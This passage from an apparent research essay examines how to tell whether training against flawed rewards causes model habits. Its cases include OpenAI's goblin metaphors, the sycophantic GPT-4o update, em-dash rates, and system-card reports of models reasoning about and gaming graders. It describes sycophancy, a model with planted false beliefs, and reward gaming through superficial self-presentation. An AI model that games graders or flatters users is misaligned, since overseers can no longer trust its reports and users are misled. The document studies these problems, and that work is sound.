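Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the altered Llama's logits with the original's on ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose logits most often increased. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that is the subject of another false belief, and pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Kocher and colleagues analyze existing text instead of sampling from amplified logits because a behavior's tokens may be so unlikely that amplification makes the text incoherent before they appear.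 But their method identifies topics without measuring how often a behavior occurs, so it produces no dose-response curve. The planted beliefs were also false, so finding them doesn't identify a flaw in any real reward.

OLMo 2 7B would be a good subject for a first real attempt, because researchers already know which preference labels encouraged its compliance with harmful requests. An investigator could measure compliance at several values of λ between 0 and 2 and compare the results with models retrained at the matching penalties. The investigator could then repeat the measurement on a model retrained with those preference labels swapped, to see whether removing the known cause flattens the amplified curve.

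## Closed models: successive releases and developers' own accounts

When a company publishes neither weights nor checkpoints, outsiders can only compare the versions it releases. If a behavior becomes more common from one version to the next, something changed, but the comparison alone doesn't show that the cause was more optimization against a flawed reward. To learn the cause, outsiders depend mostly on what the developer chooses to publish.

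### Why releases are not doses

A model's version number doesn't measure how much optimization the model has had. A company that switches to a new pretrained model starts again from a new reference policy, so a later version may have had a smaller dose than an earlier one. The versions may also differ in their fine-tuning data, mix of rewards, system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation) and intended personality.

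One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company often tested many small changes to training separately and then combined them. An outsider who found more flattery after an update could not tell from that measurement alone which change caused it.

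Releases are also a selected sample, because developers hold back versions that fail their tests. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behavior problems. If sycophancy stays flat across later releases, the rewards may have improved, or the tests may have caught the worse versions. Growth in reward exploitation is more likely to show up in behaviors that the company doesn't measure.

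In some series, sycophancy falls in later releases. Anthropic reports that it fell markedly from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, while excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing replies became slightly more common. A change in the rewards or data is a more likely explanation for the drop than a higher dose of optimization, because Anthropic was already working against sycophancy in Sonnet 4.5.

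### The goblin metaphors

The best-documented case of a habit that grew across releases is OpenAI's models putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why they began doing this. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

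These figures didn't alarm the company at the time. A few months later, mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

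The prompt partly explained the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

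OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21. If mentions of creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, a result of at least 16 out of 21 would occur only about 1% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because OpenAI singled out this reward after seeing how it scored the answers.

OpenAI also tracked mentions over the course of training, which gives a real dose-response curve. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% of other answers.

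An investigator could easily have chosen the answers without the prompt as a negative control, since the reward never scored them. The habit's rise in those answers would then have seemed to result from some general drift rather than the reward. OpenAI concludes instead that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other answers. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, deference to hints spread to prompts where it earned no reward.

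Reused data probably spread the habit further. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a later model can copy a habit that an earlier one learned from a reward. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

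### What outsiders could see

Users noticed the creatures on their own, and anyone could select the Nerdy personality and compare its answers with the default ones. Outsiders would have much more trouble measuring a change in how often a rare word appears. If "goblin" appeared in one of every 10,000 answers before GPT-5.1, detecting a 175% rise with 80% reliability would take nearly 100,000 answers from each version. OpenAI could instead count mentions in ChatGPT's traffic.

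| Evidence | Who could obtain it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| More creatures in newer versions | Outsiders roughly, OpenAI precisely | Something changed between versions |
| More creatures with Nerdy selected | Outsiders and OpenAI | The prompt, or training connected with it, plays a part |
| Nerdy's share of all mentions | OpenAI | The habit is concentrated in one product feature |
| Higher reward for creature answers to the same task | OpenAI | The reward favored creatures, or something that came with them |
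| Mentions rising during training, with and without the prompt | OpenAI | The habit grew with training and spread beyond the rewarded prompts |
| Creature words in SFT data | OpenAI | A later model could have copied the habit |

With only the evidence available to outsiders, an investigator would probably have decided that OpenAI had asked for whimsy and got it.

The later releases would have made a dose-response comparison more confusing. OpenAI retired its Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. The company attributes the drop to the retirement, so the response fell without any change in the training dose. If Nerdy's users had switched to other personalities that mentioned goblins at the usual rate, goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

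GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause of these mentions. An outsider who knew only that OpenAI had retired the personality might have concluded from the increase that Nerdy had not caused them.

### Playfulness and its by-product

OpenAI designed a reward to make the Nerdy personality playful and did not intend it to encourage mentions of goblins. The company published a curve only for the creatures, but if the reward worked as intended, playfulness rose too. Both the intended trait and the unintended one would then have increased during the same training under the same reward, so playfulness could not have served as a comparison trait that stays flat.

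It is less clear whether the goblins spread because the reward overvalued them or because they accompanied another trait it favored. OpenAI says it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures, which suggests that the reward overvalued them. But the published comparison matched answers by task, not by wording. The answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, so the reward could have favored their style rather than the creatures. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the same answer again would help settle this.

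The habit is also hard to judge by gold reward, at least when a grader sees one answer at a time. OpenAI points out that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming. Repetition makes the goblins annoying, so the average quality of single answers could stay flat while regular users grew tired of the habit.

OpenAI has since removed the reward signal from training and filtered creature words out of the data. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, its answers alone won't show how much each change contributed.

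### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company published two accounts, one of which disclosed more about training than the other.

The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, focuses on the product. OpenAI intended the update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. However, it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, and the model's answers became overly supportive but disingenuous. The company had designed ChatGPT to be supportive, and it acknowledged that desirable qualities like this can have unintended side effects.

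In the second account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

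A change like this can make a model more sycophantic without any increase in optimization. Suppose the primary reward subtracts half a unit for each flattering answer, user feedback adds one unit, and 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter. At s = 4, training on the primary reward alone reduces flattery to 3%. If the developer instead averages the two rewards, each flattering answer gains a quarter of a unit, and training at the same s raises flattery to 40%. An outsider who saw 3% in one release and 40% in the next might infer a much larger dose, although only the reward weights had changed.

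OpenAI's disclosure makes a reward-based explanation much more credible than the behavior alone would. But the company calls it an early assessment, and neither account describes a version retrained without the thumbs signal. Withdrawing the update restored the previous model, which reversed every change at once. Late on the Sunday before the rollback, OpenAI had also changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. Measured flattery could therefore have fallen after that night without any change in the model's weights.

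The episode also shows that a measure of quality can share the reward's flaw. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the update in a live comparison. OpenAI judges such comparisons partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

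### Em dashes across companies

Models from different companies differ in even more ways than releases from one company. The em dash, which many readers now associate with AI writing, is a good example because anyone can count it. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. In a second condition, he added an instruction to write flowing prose without headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

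| Model | Company | Plain request | Request for prose without formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so several of the models fall well within the human range.

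Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark boundaries with dashes from the large amount of markdown in their training data, and that each company's RLHF then amplifies or suppresses the habit. But Freeburg acknowledges using "RLHF" as shorthand for many differences between companies, including how they select training data, which examples they use for fine-tuning, whether they train on written principles, and what default system prompts they set. GPT-4.1 and Llama differ in all of these ways at once.

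The explanation is also hard to refute, as Freeburg concedes, because a high rate counts as amplification and a low rate as suppression. Other explanations fit the table about as well. Models may have learned the em dash from digitized nineteenth-century books, or raters may have rewarded it because it sounds educated. Only the raters' preference would involve optimization against a flawed reward, and someone would still have to show that the dashes made the writing worse.

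The three OpenAI models show the problem with treating releases as doses. The em dash rate rises from 4.12 in GPT-4o to 10.62 in GPT-4.1, then falls to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Deliberate adjustment could explain at least part of this. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted em dash use in response to user preference. Freeburg suggests that the later fall was also deliberate, but infers this from the fall itself.

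The only comparison within one model family uses Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruction-tuned version produced none in 9,241. If the two models had the same underlying rate, all four dashes would appear in the base model's text about 5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that later training removed the em dashes. Freeburg wants a similar comparison in a family where training makes em dashes more common. DeepSeek V3 is a candidate, since Liu, Chen and colleagues have already studied its base model.

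Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In a second run of the plain request, GPT-5.4's rate was 0.75, compared with 1.43 in the first. The rate also depends on the task, and GPT-4.1's rose to 14.03 when the essays were 5,000 words long. Comparing successive releases therefore requires the same prompts and answer lengths, and several runs of each version.

### Evidence of what developers intended

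Investigators studying a closed model have to infer which traits its developer wanted, mainly from the company's own publications. Behavior specifications are the most explicit of these. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI is unlikely to have chosen flattery as a policy.

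A written rule doesn't show what the reward favored. A reward model that researchers fitted to judgments based on Anthropic's constitution still favored sycophancy. A specification also can't rule out imitation as the cause of a behavior, because a model can copy a discouraged habit from its training examples.

System prompts are more useful because outsiders can sometimes change them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction that OpenAI added to Codex for GPT-5.5, which bans talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. Such a specific ban is good evidence that the model still tends to mention these creatures needlessly and that OpenAI doesn't want it to.

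OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction. An outsider could run the same tasks with and without the instruction to measure how much it suppresses the habit. Any excess mentions of creatures without the instruction must come from the model's weights or the rest of the prompt. The comparison can't show whether the model learned the habit from a reward or from copied examples, and both probably contributed in GPT-5.5.

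Product announcements help identify the qualities a developer set out to encourage, such as playfulness or support, but they are less helpful for classifying the behavior that results. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to be supportive and regarded its flattery as a side effect, but no measurement marks where support becomes flattery. Companies also write these explanations after users complain, when it is convenient to call an unpopular trait an accident. OpenAI's statement that it had added a particular reward signal is more informative than its statement that it meant well, because outsiders could in principle test such a signal's effect on an open model.

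### Training trends in system cards

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, occasionally describe how a behavior changed during training. Two from 2026 cover reasoning about graders, which relates to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the most concerning trend in training was the model's growing tendency to speculate about graders. Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the stated task. In one episode, an early version of the model listed what a grader would probably check while it was adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, although nothing in the task mentioned grading.

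Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders in the model's internal activations. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions, on tens of thousands of episodes from throughout reinforcement learning. About 5% showed unspoken awareness of a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, the model also seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

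These percentages are averages over training, so they don't form a dose-response curve. The comparison with earlier models is anecdotal, and the direction of the trend depends on the measure. The clearest written examples came from relatively early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear instances in the final model. The tendency may have weakened, or the model may have stopped writing it down. Unwanted outward behavior fell overall compared with previous models. But when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment, the model's review noted that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training.

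Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, contains something closer to a dose series. Anthropic measured grader awareness at successive points in training with three indicators. Two came from the autoencoder, one for noticing a grader and one for exploiting it. The third was a monitor that searched the model's written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions. All three rose, mainly in coding environments where Anthropic thought the model could most easily exploit a language-model grader.

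The lower-risk environments are a useful comparison because awareness should have risen there too if the model had begun to think about grading everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic sorted the environments by several factors, including their prompts and objectives, and any of these could affect how often the model thinks about graders.

Anthropic also intervened in the model, adjusting its internal activations to suppress grader awareness in the higher-risk environments. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions, and its reward for behavior fell. This is evidence that grader awareness helped the model earn reward, partly through presentation habits that Anthropic describes as superficial and not obviously desirable. Anthropic found no large increase in misaligned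 behavior from the intervention.

An outsider testing the released model might have seen little sign of this growth, because grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. When the company rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also contribute to the habits.

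Anthropic ran these analyses on a version of the model that differs from the released one in ways that could change the results. It has also identified, but not reported, an experiment that would artificially increase grader awareness and check whether the model exploits its tasks more often. Repeating the training with graders that are harder to exploit would test the other half of the explanation, that weaknesses in the graders made the awareness grow.
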